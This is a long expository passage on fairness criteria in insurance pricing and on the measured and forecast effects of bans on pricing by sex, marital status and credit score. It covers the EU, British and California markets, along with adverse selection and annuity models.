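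Suppose that 60 percent of high-risk labels are correct in both groups and that the label catches 60 percent of those who reoffend. Of 100 Black defendants, 51 reoffend, and the label catches about 31 of them. If 60 percent of labels are correct, about 20 others are wrongly labeled, which is 42 percent of the 49 who don't reoffend. Of 100 white defendants, 39 reoffend, and the same calculation gives about 16 wrong labels among the 61 who don't, or 26 percent.

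Both theorems concern yes-or-no outcomes. They apply to the invented market because every claim there costs the same, but real insurance claims also vary in size.

### A price without proxy discrimination that fails all three

Lindholm and colleagues built an example in which a price contains no proxy discrimination but still violates all three group criteria. One permitted feature, X₁, determines a customer's expected claims. Another, X₂, affects only how widely claims vary around that expectation. The protected feature, D, adds no information about claims once the insurer knows X₁ and X₂, but it is correlated with both:

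Y ~ Normal(mean X₁, variance 1 + X₂²), correlation of D with X₁ = 0.1 and with X₂ = 0.9

The best-estimate price is X₁ whether or not the insurer uses D, so D cannot affect the price. Claims in this example can be negative, so it is a mathematical device and not a realistic portfolio.

The price fails the test of equal average prices because X₁ is correlated with D. It fails the test of equal errors because, among customers with the same claims, D still helps predict the price. In a simulation by Lindholm and colleagues, the variance of the price is 0.604 among customers with claims of 0 and 0.520 among those who also have a D of 0.

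The example is good evidence against requiring equal average prices or equal errors in insurance, but much weaker evidence against cost matching. Lindholm and colleagues use a strict version of cost matching, which requires the whole distribution of claims at a given price to be the same for every value of D. The price fails this version because customers with extreme values of D tend to have extreme values of X₂, so the spread of claims differs. But customers who pay a given price have average claims equal to that price whatever their D, so the price satisfies the version that compares only averages. Lindholm and colleagues themselves suggest looking for weaker forms of the criteria.

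It also shows that requiring equal average prices awkwardly restricts some insurers more than others. Another insurer whose customers happen to have no correlation between X₁ and D could go on pricing by X₁, but the first insurer could not. In the invented market, an insurer with equal numbers of men and women in each job could charge builders 550 and office workers 450, while its competitor would have to charge everyone 500 for the same risks.

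### Whether the dispute is about what counts

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of criteria don't express rival principles. People disagree about whether a difference between groups comes from free choices or unjust circumstances, and each view has both an individual and a group version.

| Source of the difference | Individual version | Group version |
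|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare people's records as they stand | Cost matching |
| Unjust circumstances | Adjust records for the group's disadvantage, then compare | Equal average outcomes |

In one of Binns's examples, a bank finds that women have a worse repayment record than men, partly because clerks were more lenient with men's deadlines. The bank could adjust women's records before comparing applicants, or it could approve equal shares of men and women. Under either policy, a man might complain that he lost a loan to a less qualified woman. If the bank found no unfairness behind the gap, it could compare the records as they are, or check that its predictions are equally reliable for both sexes.

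The invented market supports this argument. Someone who thinks sex and occupation both count can accept the best-estimate price as fair to individuals and as matching cost in both groups. Someone who thinks neither counts can accept 500 for everyone as fair to individuals or because it makes the group averages equal. Someone who counts occupation but not sex can defend the discrimination-free price by the distance rule, or by a group criterion that Boonen and colleagues call conditional demographic parity, since men and women in the same job pay the same average price. In each case, the price depends on which features the person counts and stays the same whether fairness is judged for individuals or for groups.

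Binns also points out that the COMPAS dispute was between two criteria for group fairness. A court that decided group fairness mattered would still have had to choose between the two criteria.

Agreeing on what counts does not remove every conflict. Suppose everyone accepted that men make more insurance claims because of free choices. Cost matching would then keep premiums in line with claims, but men who never claim would still pay more on average than women who never claim, and someone could reasonably care about both facts. Binns treats equal error rates as a response to structural injustice, but someone can also want equal rates simply because wrong predictions hurt people who did nothing to deserve it.

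Group adjustments can also be unfair to individuals even when people agree about the injustice. The bank in the example also learns that women are more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. If it adjusts every woman's record to allow for this, childless women benefit and single fathers don't. A bank that knows who is a single parent can make the allowance directly, but a bank that doesn't will misjudge some people whether or not it adjusts. Binns concedes that decision-makers have no clear way to decide how similar two people are, and that it is hard to establish how much of a gap comes from injustice. The argument shows that "individuals or groups" is often the wrong question, but some trade-offs remain even when people agree about what is unjust.

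### Matching prices to cost within groups

Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026), in *Balance and Fairness Through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, develop cost matching into a practical method. They have in mind features such as disability that an insurer may use but might have to defend. Following an argument by Baumann and Loi (2023), they reason that the insurer treats two groups fairly if customers who pay the same premium can expect the same payout on average. Their formal requirement, called multicalibration, is

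E[Y | price = p, S = s] = p

for every price p and every value s of the sensitive feature S.

One of their procedures starts with existing prices, sorts customers into ten price bands, and divides each band into cells by the sensitive feature. In each cell, it compares average claims with the average price and moves the price partway towards the claims. For cells with few customers, the correction relies more on the average error for the whole band. It repeats these steps until the remaining corrections are very small.

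Denuit and colleagues tried matching cost within groups on 677,991 French car insurance policies. On policies not used to train the model, a standard measure of prediction error fell from 36,311 to 33,883 when they corrected each price band as a whole, and to 33,780 when they also corrected within groups. About 96 percent of the improvement therefore came from correcting whole bands. The group correction also made the model somewhat worse at ranking customers from low to high risk. The sensitive feature was the age of the car, which few people would consider sensitive, so the results are weak evidence of how the correction would affect disabled customers.

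The method is little use when the law bans the feature. Denuit and colleagues prove that the corrected price will depend on the banned feature unless the original price already explains any difference in average claims between the groups. In the invented market, correcting the unaware prices of 610 and 390 separately for men and women gives 650 and 450 for men, and 550 and 350 for women. These are the best-estimate prices, which the ban is meant to prevent.

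### What group targets cost

An insurer that can't vary prices by sex within a job can still change what men and women pay on average by raising prices for some jobs and lowering them for others. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, study such transfers, in which surcharges on some customer classes fund rebates to others. For any group target that transfers can reach, they find the transfer that keeps premiums closest to individual risk, measured by the average squared gap between the two.

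With only two jobs, each target in the invented market has one possible transfer:

| Target | Transfer | Builders pay | Office workers pay | Average squared gap from expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 610 | 390 | 6,400 |
| Each sex pays its own average claims | 107 from each office worker's price to each builder's | 717 | 283 | 17,778 |
| Both sexes pay the same on average | 110 from each builder's price to each office worker's | 500 | 500 | 18,500 |

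Charging each sex its own average claims is almost as inaccurate here as charging everyone the same. Hansen and colleagues explain that overcharges and undercharges can cancel out within a group, so the group's average price can be exactly right while its members pay the wrong amounts. A regulator who checks only averages would approve the 717 that a female builder pays.

Hansen and colleagues also show that perfectly accurate prices require a separate class for each level of expected claims. The invented market would need four classes, each containing only one sex, so anyone who knew a customer's price could work out the customer's sex. Mixing men and women in the same class necessarily makes some prices less accurate. The amount of accuracy lost by meeting a group target depends on how the groups are spread across the classes, and it can be very different for two classifications that seem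 equally mixed.

The result also depends on whose premiums the regulator examines. The second transfer in the table balances because half the insurer's current customers are builders. If 60 percent of its future customers were builders, the surcharges would exceed the rebates by about 21 per customer.

### The choice each position makes

People who want insurers to price by every predictive feature choose cost matching. They regard two customers as alike if their expected claims are equal, and they accept average prices of 630 for men and 370 for women. They also have to accept that men who never claim pay more than women who never claim.

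People who reject the use of sex, no matter what it predicts, regard a man and a woman in the same job as alike. In the invented market, their position means giving up cost matching. Whether they should also want equal average prices depends on why they object to using sex. Someone who objects to charging people for their sex can accept a surcharge on builders. But someone who thinks insurers should not compound past injustice may want to narrow a racial gap in average prices even after the insurer has stopped using race.

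Cost matching also fits well with laws that allow a protected feature when the insurer can justify it, because matching provides evidence that a price difference is proportionate to risk. The strictest of these laws make insurers look for an alternative, such as distance driven. Such an alternative could let the insurer match cost in both sexes without using sex, though men would still pay 630 on average and women 370.

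People who would average sex out of the price still treat occupation as relevant, but only for the 100 that building work itself adds. Their price satisfies individual fairness but fails all three group criteria. Women pay 100 more on average than they cost, and men still pay 60 more than women. Supporters have to defend the women's overpayment as a result of ignoring sex, and the difference between men and women as a fair charge for more dangerous work.

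## What bans have done to prices

In the invented car market, deleting sex roughly halves the gap between men's and women's average premiums. Real insurers use many more features and compete for customers, so the effects of a real ban are harder to predict. Economists have forecast these effects by removing sex from insurers' pricing models, and tried to measure them by comparing what men and women paid before and after a ban. Most of the precise figures published about the EU's ban, which took effect in December 2012, are forecasts.

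### Forecasts paid for by insurers

The Association of British Insurers commissioned Oxera's *The Use of Gender in Insurance Pricing* (2010) while the *Test-Achats* case was still before the court. For car insurance, the actuarial consultancy EMB calculated each policy's expected claims with and without sex as a factor, using claims models that several large insurers had supplied for a 2008 study. Removing sex from the calculation raised expected claims by almost 25 percent on average for women under 25 and lowered them by about 10 percent for men under 25. For some young women, the increase was more than 50 percent.

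EMB refitted the models to the insurers' estimates instead of to actual claims. This limited how far occupation, car type and other features could stand in for sex, so the forecast probably overstates how much premiums would change. One large insurer, which let the other features adjust freely, predicted that 17-year-old women would pay 15 percent more and 17-year-old men 15 percent less. Its customers differed from EMB's, so the freer adjustment may explain only part of the difference between the two forecasts.

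Oxera based its forecasts for life cover and annuities on simple examples. In one, women pay £25 for life cover, men pay £30, and 30 percent of customers are women. A single price of £28.50 would bring in the same total. But the insurer has to set the price without knowing how many men and women will buy, so it might charge everyone £30 to be safe. In the other, £100,000 buys a 60-year-old man an annuity of £6,000 a year and a woman £5,500. With the same mix of customers, the insurer could pay everyone £5,850. But if it feared attracting too many women, who live longer, it might pay everyone £5,500. Men would then lose £500 a year and women would gain nothing.

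The German insurers' association paid for a second study, which covered several EU countries. Its results appear in Oxera's *Gender and insurance* (2011).

| Who would lose | Forecast for Britain (2010) | Forecast for several EU countries (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Young women buying car insurance | Pay almost 25% more (under 25) | Pay at least 11% more (aged 20) |
| Women buying life cover | Pay 14–20% more | Pay about 30% more or higher (aged 40) |
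| Men buying annuities | Receive 3–8% less | Receive about 5% less or lower (aged 65) |

The forecasts for life cover differ partly because the gap between men's and women's death rates is wider in some countries, such as Poland and Spain, than in others.

The forecasts aren't wrong just because insurers opposed the ban and had a reason to publicise its costs. If women cost less to insure and the law requires a single price, women will pay more. The British government's impact assessment also predicted rises of up to 25 percent for young women and a 10 percent reduction for men, according to HM Treasury's *The Use of Gender in Pricing Insurance Policies* (2019). The predicted safety margin is more doubtful, because it relied largely on what insurers said they would do.

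### A simulation with German car premiums

In *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014) also forecast the ban's effects rather than measured them. They used one German insurer's prices from 2011, the year before the ban, for about 37,000 policies that each covered a single driver. The journal version came out in 2016.

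The researchers first tried to estimate the effect of sex from claims, but a single year contained too few claims for reliable results. They used premiums instead, assuming that the insurer had based them on a sound model. A regression of premiums on sex, age, car, distance driven, claims history and other features gave these differences between men and women who were otherwise alike:

| Age | Women's yearly premium compared with men's |
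|---|---|
| 21–25 | €129 less |
| 41–45 | €8 more |
| 71–75 | €37 more |

They then compared two ways of complying with the ban. The insurer could delete sex and refit the model, or use Pope and Sydnor's method of including sex and averaging it out. The two methods gave almost identical prices for most ages. The largest difference was for young women, who would pay significantly less if the insurer deleted sex, because other features would act as proxies for it.

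The leakage formula explains this pattern. Among drivers aged 21 to 25, sex had a large effect on the premium, and men's cars were much more powerful than women's (78 kilowatts on average, against 59). In middle age, men's cars were still more powerful, but sex had little effect on the premium, so there was almost no sex effect for the car's power to stand in for.

Aseervatham and colleagues also ran a test on artificial data, in which a correlation of 0.6 between sex and a permitted feature restored about 30 percent of the gap that averaging would remove. The strongest correlation they reported in the German data was about 0.3. But their list of pricing features did not include occupation, which many British insurers use. One British insurer told Oxera that age was its only rating factor more strongly correlated with sex than occupation. Leakage could therefore be greater in Britain than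 in the German simulation.

### British car premiums after the ban

The AA, a British motoring organisation, found that car insurance premiums for men aged 17 to 22 barely changed after the ban, while young women's rose by about 12 percent, according to ITIJ's *Industry adapts to gender rule*. EMB's forecast had implied that young women's premiums would rise by nearly 40 percent relative to young men's. The measured change was about a third of that, though EMB's age group was slightly older.

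Proxies may explain some of the shortfall, but other things changed too. *More for less?* (Cannon, Cipriani and Bazar-Rosen, 2016) uses British quotes collected in June 2012 and June 2013. Between those dates the ban took effect, and in April 2013 a new law made injury claims cheaper to settle and fraud harder. Either change could have lowered a young man's quote. Comparing men with women removes any effect that was the same for both, but young men have more serious accidents, so the new law may have lowered their premiums more. If so, the 12 percent figure overstates the effect of the ban.

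Premiums had also been falling before the ban. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Gender Neutral Insurance*, Simon Douglas, the director of AA Insurance, said at the time that this would make the differences less noticeable. He also said the ban had led insurers to reconsider how they used age, occupation, postcode and car model.

The AA's later figures suggested that insurers were giving occupation more weight. The credit rating agency Fitch replied in Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance* that a person's job reveals something about their driving habits and lifestyle. Fitch pointed to a 2011 survey by the comparison site Confused.com, in which harbour pilots, mostly men, got lower quotes than nurses, mostly women.

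That survey doesn't support Fitch's conclusion, because insurers could still use sex in 2011 and had no reason to give occupation extra weight as a proxy for it. Leakage should appear only after the ban, as a change in what people in different jobs pay. In a 2015 paper, Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, compared British quotes from before and after the ban and found signs that insurers were using occupation as a proxy for sex when they priced cover for young drivers. Fitch may still be right that occupation also predicts claims independently of sex, as it does in the invented market.

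British men still paid more than women on average after the ban. Ledger Insights' *The impact of tech on insurance discrimination* cites a Confused.com figure of £27 for the gap shortly afterwards. More than a decade later, customers who gave their title as "Mr" still often received higher quotes. In Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms*, the head of the comparison site Quotezone said that differences in occupation, mileage, claims or convictions could explain this. These averages can't show whether insurers are evading the ban, because even if insurers averaged out the effect of sex, men would still pay more if they drove further or had more convictions.

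### California's ban

California banned car insurers from using sex to set rates on January 1, 2019. The regulation was meant to fit a new state law that let residents identify as non-binary, according to *Gendered Market Devices* (2024). An insurer with one rate for men and another for women has no obvious rate for someone who is neither.

Pew Charitable Trusts' *What?* (2019) reports that Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor who had helped survey state insurance laws, did not expect premiums to change much. Under Proposition 103, sex already affected premiums less in California than in many other states.

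*Gender-Neutral Pricing and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), a preliminary draft by the University of Warwick economist Ozge Demirci, measures how California's ban on using gender to price car insurance affected what drivers paid. Demirci used a national survey of Americans' car insurance spending from 2010 to 2020. Before the ban, men under 25 in California paid about 13 percent more than similar women, while older men and women paid nearly the same.

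Premiums can change for many reasons, so Demirci compared the change in the gap for young Californians with the change for people whom the ban should not have affected:

effect of the ban = change in the gap between young men and women in California − change in the gap in the comparison group

| Comparison group | Fall in the gap, with adjustments | Approximate 95% range | Fall without adjustments |
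|---|---|---|---|
| Older Californians | 6.2 percentage points | 1 to 11 | 4.8 |
| Young people in states that still allowed pricing by sex | 4.1 percentage points | 1 to 8 | 1.1 |

The adjustments account for differences such as age, marital status, education and type of car. The gap narrowed because young men paid less and young women paid more. About half of the gap remained when older Californians were the comparison group. Insurers could still charge young men more for driving more miles or having worse records, so leakage may not explain all of the remaining gap.

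The comparison with older Californians assumes that the ban did not affect them. If insurers had been charging older women more than older men, the ban would have raised older men's premiums relative to older women's. Demirci's method subtracts that change, so it would overstate the fall in the young drivers' gap. The comparison with other states avoids this problem, but its result almost disappears without the adjustments. Its margin of error is also probably too narrow, because only one state changed its law and anything else that happened in California at the same time would look like an effect of the ban.

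The survey also recorded spending rather than the price of a fixed policy. If a young woman responded to a higher premium by buying less cover, her spending would rise by less than the price. The data cover only two years after the ban, and in one of them, 2020, the pandemic sharply reduced driving.

### Pickup trucks as a proxy

California insurers have to file their pricing formulas with the state, so researchers can see how the formulas changed after the ban. In 2010, one British insurer told Oxera that it might respond to a ban by moving cars that men preferred into a more expensive class. About 70 percent of the Mini drivers insured by one company were women, compared with 30 percent of its BMW drivers.

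Demirci found a similar change in California. She used a national travel survey to identify the cars most associated with men under 25, which included several pickup trucks, and looked up the risk scores that insurers gave those cars. Before the ban, insurers scored them about 7 percent riskier than cars that young men were no more likely to drive than other people were. Afterwards, the difference was about 14 percent.

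Spending followed the same pattern. Pickup owners of any age or sex paid about 9 percent more after the ban, while the change for owners of the more neutral cars was small and not statistically significant. Like the female builder in the invented market, a woman of 50 who drives a pickup to work may therefore be paying part of a surcharge that insurers once put on young men.

The filings are good evidence that insurers changed their scores, but weaker evidence of why they did. The spending analysis covered only Californians. If pickups became more expensive to repair across the country, or caused more damage in crashes, their owners' premiums would have risen even without a ban. Comparing pickup owners in California with those in states that still allowed pricing by sex would help separate these explanations.

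The available features also predict sex poorly. Together, the characteristics in the travel survey, including age, explained only about 16 percent of the variation in whether someone was a man under 25. Insurers also did not appear to put more weight on every possible proxy. Single Californians paid about 10 percent more than married ones before the ban, and this difference hardly changed afterwards.

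### Why the effect depends on age

Insurers know little about how a new driver drives, so knowing the driver's sex helps them a lot in estimating risk. After ten years, they have a record of the driver's accidents and convictions, which contains much of the same information. Men and women also differ most in risk when they are young. Lara, who became California's insurance commissioner in January 2019, predicted that the changes would mainly affect new drivers and would "even out as you gain more driving experience".

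Before California's ban, consumer groups found that many insurers charged women over 40 more than men. Doug Heller of the Consumer Federation of America said many women across the country paid hundreds of dollars more, and in several cases $500 more, according to Route Fifty's *California Now Prohibits Use of Gender in Determining Auto Insurance Rates* (2019). A ban should help these women. The British insurer that let its other features adjust expected the ban's effect to reverse at about age 50, with 75-year-old women paying about 10 percent less and men of that age about 4 percent more.

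This reversal weakens the argument that surcharges even out over a lifetime for age but not for sex. The German insurer's prices suggest that surcharges for sex could mostly even out too. Suppose a man and a woman both drive from 18 to 85, always with the same kind of car and driving record, and the price difference between them at each age is the one that applied in 2011. The woman has paid about €900 less than the man by age 25, but only about €95 less by 85, because the surcharges on older women have cancelled most of her early discount.

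The calculation ignores interest and uses one insurer's prices in a single year, and the estimates for the oldest and youngest drivers are imprecise. A similar lifetime total also doesn't help young women who can't afford a car now. But the calculation suggests that in some markets a ban mostly changes the ages at which men and women pay more, and has much less effect on what each sex pays over a lifetime.

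Consumer Federation of America (2019) argued that other states' commissioners could follow California without new legislation, because nearly every state already bans unfair discrimination in car insurance. Surcharges on older women are easier to challenge as unfair than discounts for young women, because there is good evidence that young men cost more to insure.

### Bans on marital status and credit scores

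Montana banned car insurers from using sex and marital status together in 1985. The All-Industry Research Advisory Council, an insurance research body, later surveyed 12 large insurers about the change in premiums, and Oxera reported the results for 23-year-olds. After the ban, drivers who differed only in sex or marital status should have paid the same price. Setting that price at 100 gives a rough estimate of what each group had paid before:

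| Drivers aged 23 | Change in premium after the ban | Implied premium before the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Single men | 27–28% lower | 138 |
| Married men | 26–29% higher | 78 |
| Single women | 18–20% higher | 84 |
| Married women | 56–59% higher | 63 |

Single men had paid about 76 percent more than married men and 64 percent more than single women, so marital status, which receives less attention than sex, made at least as much difference for young men. Montana's ban therefore changed prices much more than banning only the use of sex would have. If California adopts Lara's 2026 proposal to ban the use of marital status, the effect will probably be smaller, since single drivers there paid only about 10 percent more than married drivers on average in Demirci's data. That figure covers drivers of all ages, and the effect on the youngest could be greater.

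The Montana survey had no comparison state, so other changes in the cost of insurance could have affected the percentages. The ratios between the groups are more reliable, since a general rise in repair costs should have affected all four groups similarly.

Credit scores are a useful comparison because they are not a protected feature. The Federal Trade Commission's 2007 results imply that removing the scores from a model of car insurance claims would lower Black customers' average predicted risk by about 9 percent. This forecast doesn't account for insurers finding new predictors to replace the scores. Washington State's insurance commissioner tried to ban the scores in 2021 and 2022, but a court overturned both rules, so the state offers little evidence about the effects of a lasting ban.

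### Whether insurers raised everyone's prices

Schanze, who criticised the *Test-Achats* ruling, cited a newspaper report that the EU ban had made insurance more expensive for everyone. A ban could have this effect because an insurer that doesn't know how many men and women its new price will attract may add a margin in case it gets more of the sex that costs more to insure. Insurers also had to pay for new computer systems and documents, although most of the companies interviewed for the 2011 study did not expect this to raise premiums much.

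Oxera looked for a margin in the Netherlands and Belgium, which had required equal car premiums for men and women since 2008. Because costs differ between countries, it compared what 20-year-olds and 40-year-olds paid within each country. Dutch 20-year-olds of both sexes paid about 80 percent more than 40-year-olds. In Germany and France, which still allowed pricing by sex, 20-year-old men paid 60 to 70 percent more and 20-year-old women 35 to 40 percent more. If equal numbers of men and women bought cover, a common price without a margin would be about 50 percent above what 40-year-olds paid. Oxera concluded that equal pricing had made cover significantly more expensive than the average of the separate prices.

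The Dutch figure is too high for that explanation alone. Even an insurer whose young customers were all men could cover its costs by charging the men's rate, so uncertainty about the mix of men and women gives it no reason to charge more. Some other difference between the countries must also contribute. Young Dutch drivers may be riskier, or Dutch insurers may give larger discounts to middle-aged people. Comparing the same countries before and after 2008 would have been a better test.

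Wallace (1984), which Oxera also cites, found that premiums for adults over 25 in Michigan rose by about 4 percent on average after the state stopped insurers from pricing by sex. The rise could reflect a margin added by insurers, an ordinary increase in costs, or adults over 25 paying for some of the reductions for young men.

There is little evidence that the ban caused a lasting increase in British premiums. HM Treasury reviewed the ban in 2019 and found that premiums had stabilised and that insurers reported no significant continuing costs. But the review relied mainly on interviews with companies and trade associations, and it could not separate the ban's effects from other changes in the market. In California, Lara only predicted that the ban would be "revenue neutral". Demirci reported that middle-aged people paid more after the ban, but her published estimates are of the gap between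 men's and women's premiums, which would not change if everyone's premiums rose by the same amount.

A temporary margin is plausible, especially for annuities. A car insurer that misjudges its mix of customers can change its prices the next year, but an annuity provider may be committed to the same payments for 30 years. Some providers told Oxera that they might need up to ten years of experience before they could offer better rates. People who retired soon after the ban could therefore have received less for the rest of their lives, even if the margin later disappeared. The studies of car insurance can't detect this loss.

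### New predictors and long-run effects

Over time, a ban could change which facts insurers collect. HM Treasury noted that telematics had grown rapidly in Britain since the ban, letting safer drivers pay less. One new insurer, Drive Like a Girl, sold policies to both sexes but required every customer to install a device that monitored their driving. If such devices spread because insurers could no longer use sex, the ban may eventually have made prices more accurate, with some loss of privacy.

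The ban may have had little to do with the growth of telematics, since the devices were also becoming cheaper. To find out, researchers would need to compare that growth in countries with and without a ban. A simulation can examine some long-run questions, such as how customers respond to new prices. *Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing*, for example, models demand and price optimization using two French car insurance datasets. But its results depend on how well the model predicts people's behaviour under rules they have not experienced.

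Insurers may already have better evidence. The EU rules still allowed them to record sex and use it to calculate reserves and buy reinsurance, as long as it did not affect what an individual paid. A regulator could ask for data on premiums and claims by sex, age and occupation from before and after the ban, then check whether the surcharge on jobs held mostly by men had grown by more than those workers' claims could explain.

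## What bans do to who buys cover

A ban changes who buys insurance as well as what they pay. Drivers are legally required to insure, but life insurance is usually optional, and many people can choose how much cover to buy. When some customers leave and others join, the insurer's average cost per customer changes, so its prices have to change too.

### How adverse selection works

Suppose 800 people have a 1 percent chance of a loss this year and another 200 have a 4 percent chance. Every loss costs 10,000. Insurers can tell the two groups apart by a protected feature, so they charge low-risk people 100 and high-risk people 400, which are their expected losses. Some people decline even these prices because they have savings or no money to spare. Half of each group buys, so insurers have 400 low-risk customers and 100 high-risk ones.

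The government then bans the feature. The 500 customers have expected losses totaling 80,000, so insurers charge everyone 160. Some low-risk people cancel because their price has risen by 60 percent, while more high-risk people buy because theirs has fallen by 60 percent. The average customer now costs more than 160, so insurers lose money and raise the price, which drives away more low-risk people. This process, called adverse selection, continues until the price equals the average cost of covering the people who still buy.

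In the worst case, no premium is high enough to cover the claims of the people who would still buy at that price. *Economic Effects of Risk Classification Bans* (Dionne and Rothschild, 2014) describes a market where people's chances of a loss are spread evenly from zero to 100 percent. Suppose they will pay hardly more than their expected loss. If the premium is half the loss, nearly everyone whose chance is below 50 percent stays out. The remaining buyers have an average chance of 75 percent, so the premium has to rise to three quarters of the loss. Most people below 75 percent then leave, and the premium keeps rising until nobody has insurance.

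Real markets can stop well short of this "death spiral". New York banned insurers from pricing individual and small-group health insurance by risk. Dionne and Rothschild report that the economists Thomas Buchmueller and John DiNardo found no significant fall in the share of people insured, but a significant shift towards less generous policies.

### Why compulsory cover matters

If the law required all 1,000 people to buy full cover, the price would be 160 and stay there. Each low-risk person would pay 60 more than before and each high-risk person 240 less. The ban would move 48,000 from the low-risk group to the high-risk group without leaving anyone uninsured. Compulsion isn't always necessary, because a low-risk person who would pay 200 rather than go without cover will buy it at 160 anyway.

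Schmeiser, Störmer and Wagner (2014), in *Possible Market Implications of Unisex Insurance Pricing*, suggest that the EU's ban on pricing by sex may cause more adverse selection in annuities and life insurance than in car insurance. Some car insurance is compulsory, though a driver can often drop cover for theft or damage to the car and keep only the legally required cover. They also warn that people with compulsory insurance may take more risks, for example if a lower premium lets a young man afford a faster car.

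People don't always sort themselves the way insurers fear. In a longer paper, *Unisex Insurance Pricing* (2014), the same researchers discuss "propitious selection", in which cautious people both avoid danger and buy more insurance. If the customers who accept a higher price are mostly cautious, the average cost will rise less than the invented example suggests.

### The argument that everyone could gain from classification

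Even insurers allowed to price by sex don't know everything their customers know about their own risk. One response is to offer a choice of policies. In the invented market, an insurer that can't identify high-risk people could sell full cover of 10,000 for 400, or cover of 2,000 for 20, which is the low-risk rate. If any more cover at the low rate would tempt high-risk people to switch to it, low-risk people who want full cover can get only a fifth of it at a price that matches their risk. Economists count the missing cover as waste because low-risk people would gladly pay what it costs to provide.

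Classification can reduce this waste, but it can also leave some people worse off. Hoy (1982), in *Categorizing Risks in the Insurance Industry*, compared markets before and after insurers receive imperfect information about who is high-risk. Classification improved matters without harming anyone only in markets where low-risk customers had not been subsidising high-risk ones beforehand.

Keith Crocker and Arthur Snow proved in 1986 that if classifying people costs nothing, those who gain from classification could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Suppose women are less often high-risk than men for some kind of insurance, and the government lifts a ban on pricing by sex. It could tax women's policies and subsidise men's until every man was as well off as under the ban. Because a smaller share of women are high-risk, low-risk women could subsidise high-risk women's full cover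 at little cost. High-risk women would then be less tempted by the policies meant for low-risk women, so insurers could make those policies more generous. Even after the tax, all women would be better off than under the ban.

Dionne and Rothschild set out what a ban does if nobody arranges any compensation:

| Where low-risk customers subsidise high-risk ones | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, with or without the ban | None |
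| Only within the lower-risk sex, and only without the ban | Some people lose and nobody gains |
| Across the whole market under the ban | The higher-risk sex gains and the lower-risk sex loses |

The proof assumes that customers know their own risk and have the same tastes, that each buys from a single insurer, and that competition removes profits. *The Efficiency of Categorical Discrimination in Insurance Markets* (Rothschild, 2011) extends the result to classification that costs money. Under Rothschild's scheme, the government provides everyone with basic cover at a common price, which preserves the transfer to high-risk people. Insurers can then classify customers freely when they sell additional cover.

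The argument against bans has a weak point, which is that the people who gain from lifting a ban could compensate those who lose, but might not. Crocker and Snow (2013), in *The Theory of Risk Classification*, distinguish an actual improvement, which harms nobody, from a potential one, in which the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. They point out that taxes and subsidies can turn a potential improvement into an actual one. But a government can lift a ban without imposing those taxes, and then the high-risk group loses. Dionne and Rothschild accept that someone who cares about that group may reasonably prefer the ban to classification without compensation. They add that a government may not know enough to set the right amount of compensation, especially when classification methods change as fast as genetic testing.

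The argument also changes if people don't yet know their own risk. As Arrow noted of equal health premiums, a common price then insures them against becoming expensive to insure. If everyone in the invented market buys full cover, a ban replaces an 80 percent chance of paying 100 and a 20 percent chance of paying 400 with a guaranteed price of 160, which is the same on average. *The Theory of Risk Classification* (Crocker, Rothschild and Snow, 2025), the newest edition of the survey, still concludes that whether classification is efficient depends on what insurers and customers know, and on whether customers learn their own risk by being classified.

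### Counting losses instead of people

Economists usually treat adverse selection as harmful because fewer people end up with insurance. The actuary Guy Thomas objects that the purpose of insurance is to pay for losses, so a better measure is

loss coverage = expected losses of people who buy ÷ expected losses of everyone

On this measure, insuring one person with a 4 percent chance of a loss counts as much as insuring four people with a 1 percent chance. Thomas argues that some adverse selection can therefore be a good thing. In the invented market, the result depends on how many people respond to the common price:

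| | Low-risk buyers | High-risk buyers | All buyers | Break-even price | Losses covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | 400 | 100 | 500 | 100 and 400 | 50% |
| Ban, few low-risk people leave | 300 | 160 | 460 | 204 | 59% |
| Ban, many low-risk people leave | 150 | 140 | 290 | 245 | 44% |
| Ban, cover compulsory | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 160 | 100% |

In the second row, 40 fewer people have insurance than before the ban, but insurers pay for more of the losses because the 60 high-risk people who join have total expected losses of 24,000, compared with 10,000 for the 100 low-risk people who leave. In the third row, 250 low-risk people leave and 40 high-risk people join, so the ban reduces both the number of people insured and the share of losses covered. With these risks, a ban raises loss coverage as long as fewer than four low-risk people leave for every high-risk person who joins.

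An economist could answer that the second row is still wasteful. The 60 new customers refused to pay 400 for cover that costs 400 to provide, and they buy it at 204 only because others pay part of the cost. The 100 people who left were willing to pay what their own cover cost, and now they have none. If the value of insurance is what people will pay for it, both the new purchases and the departures are losses.

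That reply is convincing for people who turned down cover because they didn't much want it, but less so for people who couldn't afford it. A man may refuse life insurance at 400 because he lost his job when he became seriously ill, and his children need the payout as much as anyone's. Loss coverage counts that payout in full. But it leaves out what low-risk customers pay, so a high figure doesn't prove that a ban is fair to them.

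### A model of British annuities

Before the EU's ban, Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild (2009) tried to quantify the theory in *Redistribution by insurance market regulation*. They modelled the British annuity market at a time when many people with private pension savings had to buy an annuity. These men couldn't respond to a ban by leaving the market, but they could choose a different kind of annuity.

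The data came from 12,160 people who bought annuities at 65 from one large insurer between 1981 and 1998. To an annuity provider, a high-risk customer is one who lives a long time. The researchers estimated that there were two types of customers, with life expectancies at 65 of about 9 and 23 years. About 82 percent of women and 61 percent of men belonged to the long-lived type.

Under a ban, insurers can still separate buyers by how long they expect to live by offering annuities with different payment schedules. People who expect to die early prefer payments that start large and shrink, while people who expect to live long prefer steady payments. More men than women choose the shrinking payments, so men recover part of what they lose under the ban.

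| What insurers may sell | Least shift to women, as a share of retirement wealth | Greatest efficiency cost |
|---|---|---|
| One steady annuity for everyone | 7.1% | None |
| Annuities with any pattern of payments | 3.4% | 0.02% |
| Annuities that rise or fall at a constant rate | 2.3% | 0.14% |

These figures assume equal numbers of men and women and a moderate dislike of risk. For a woman with £100,000 of pension savings, the ban would be worth £7,100 if everyone had to take the same annuity, but perhaps only £3,400 if insurers could design payments freely. Under other assumptions about how much people dislike risk, the second figure ranges from £2,100 to £4,100. The efficiency cost is tiny in every case.

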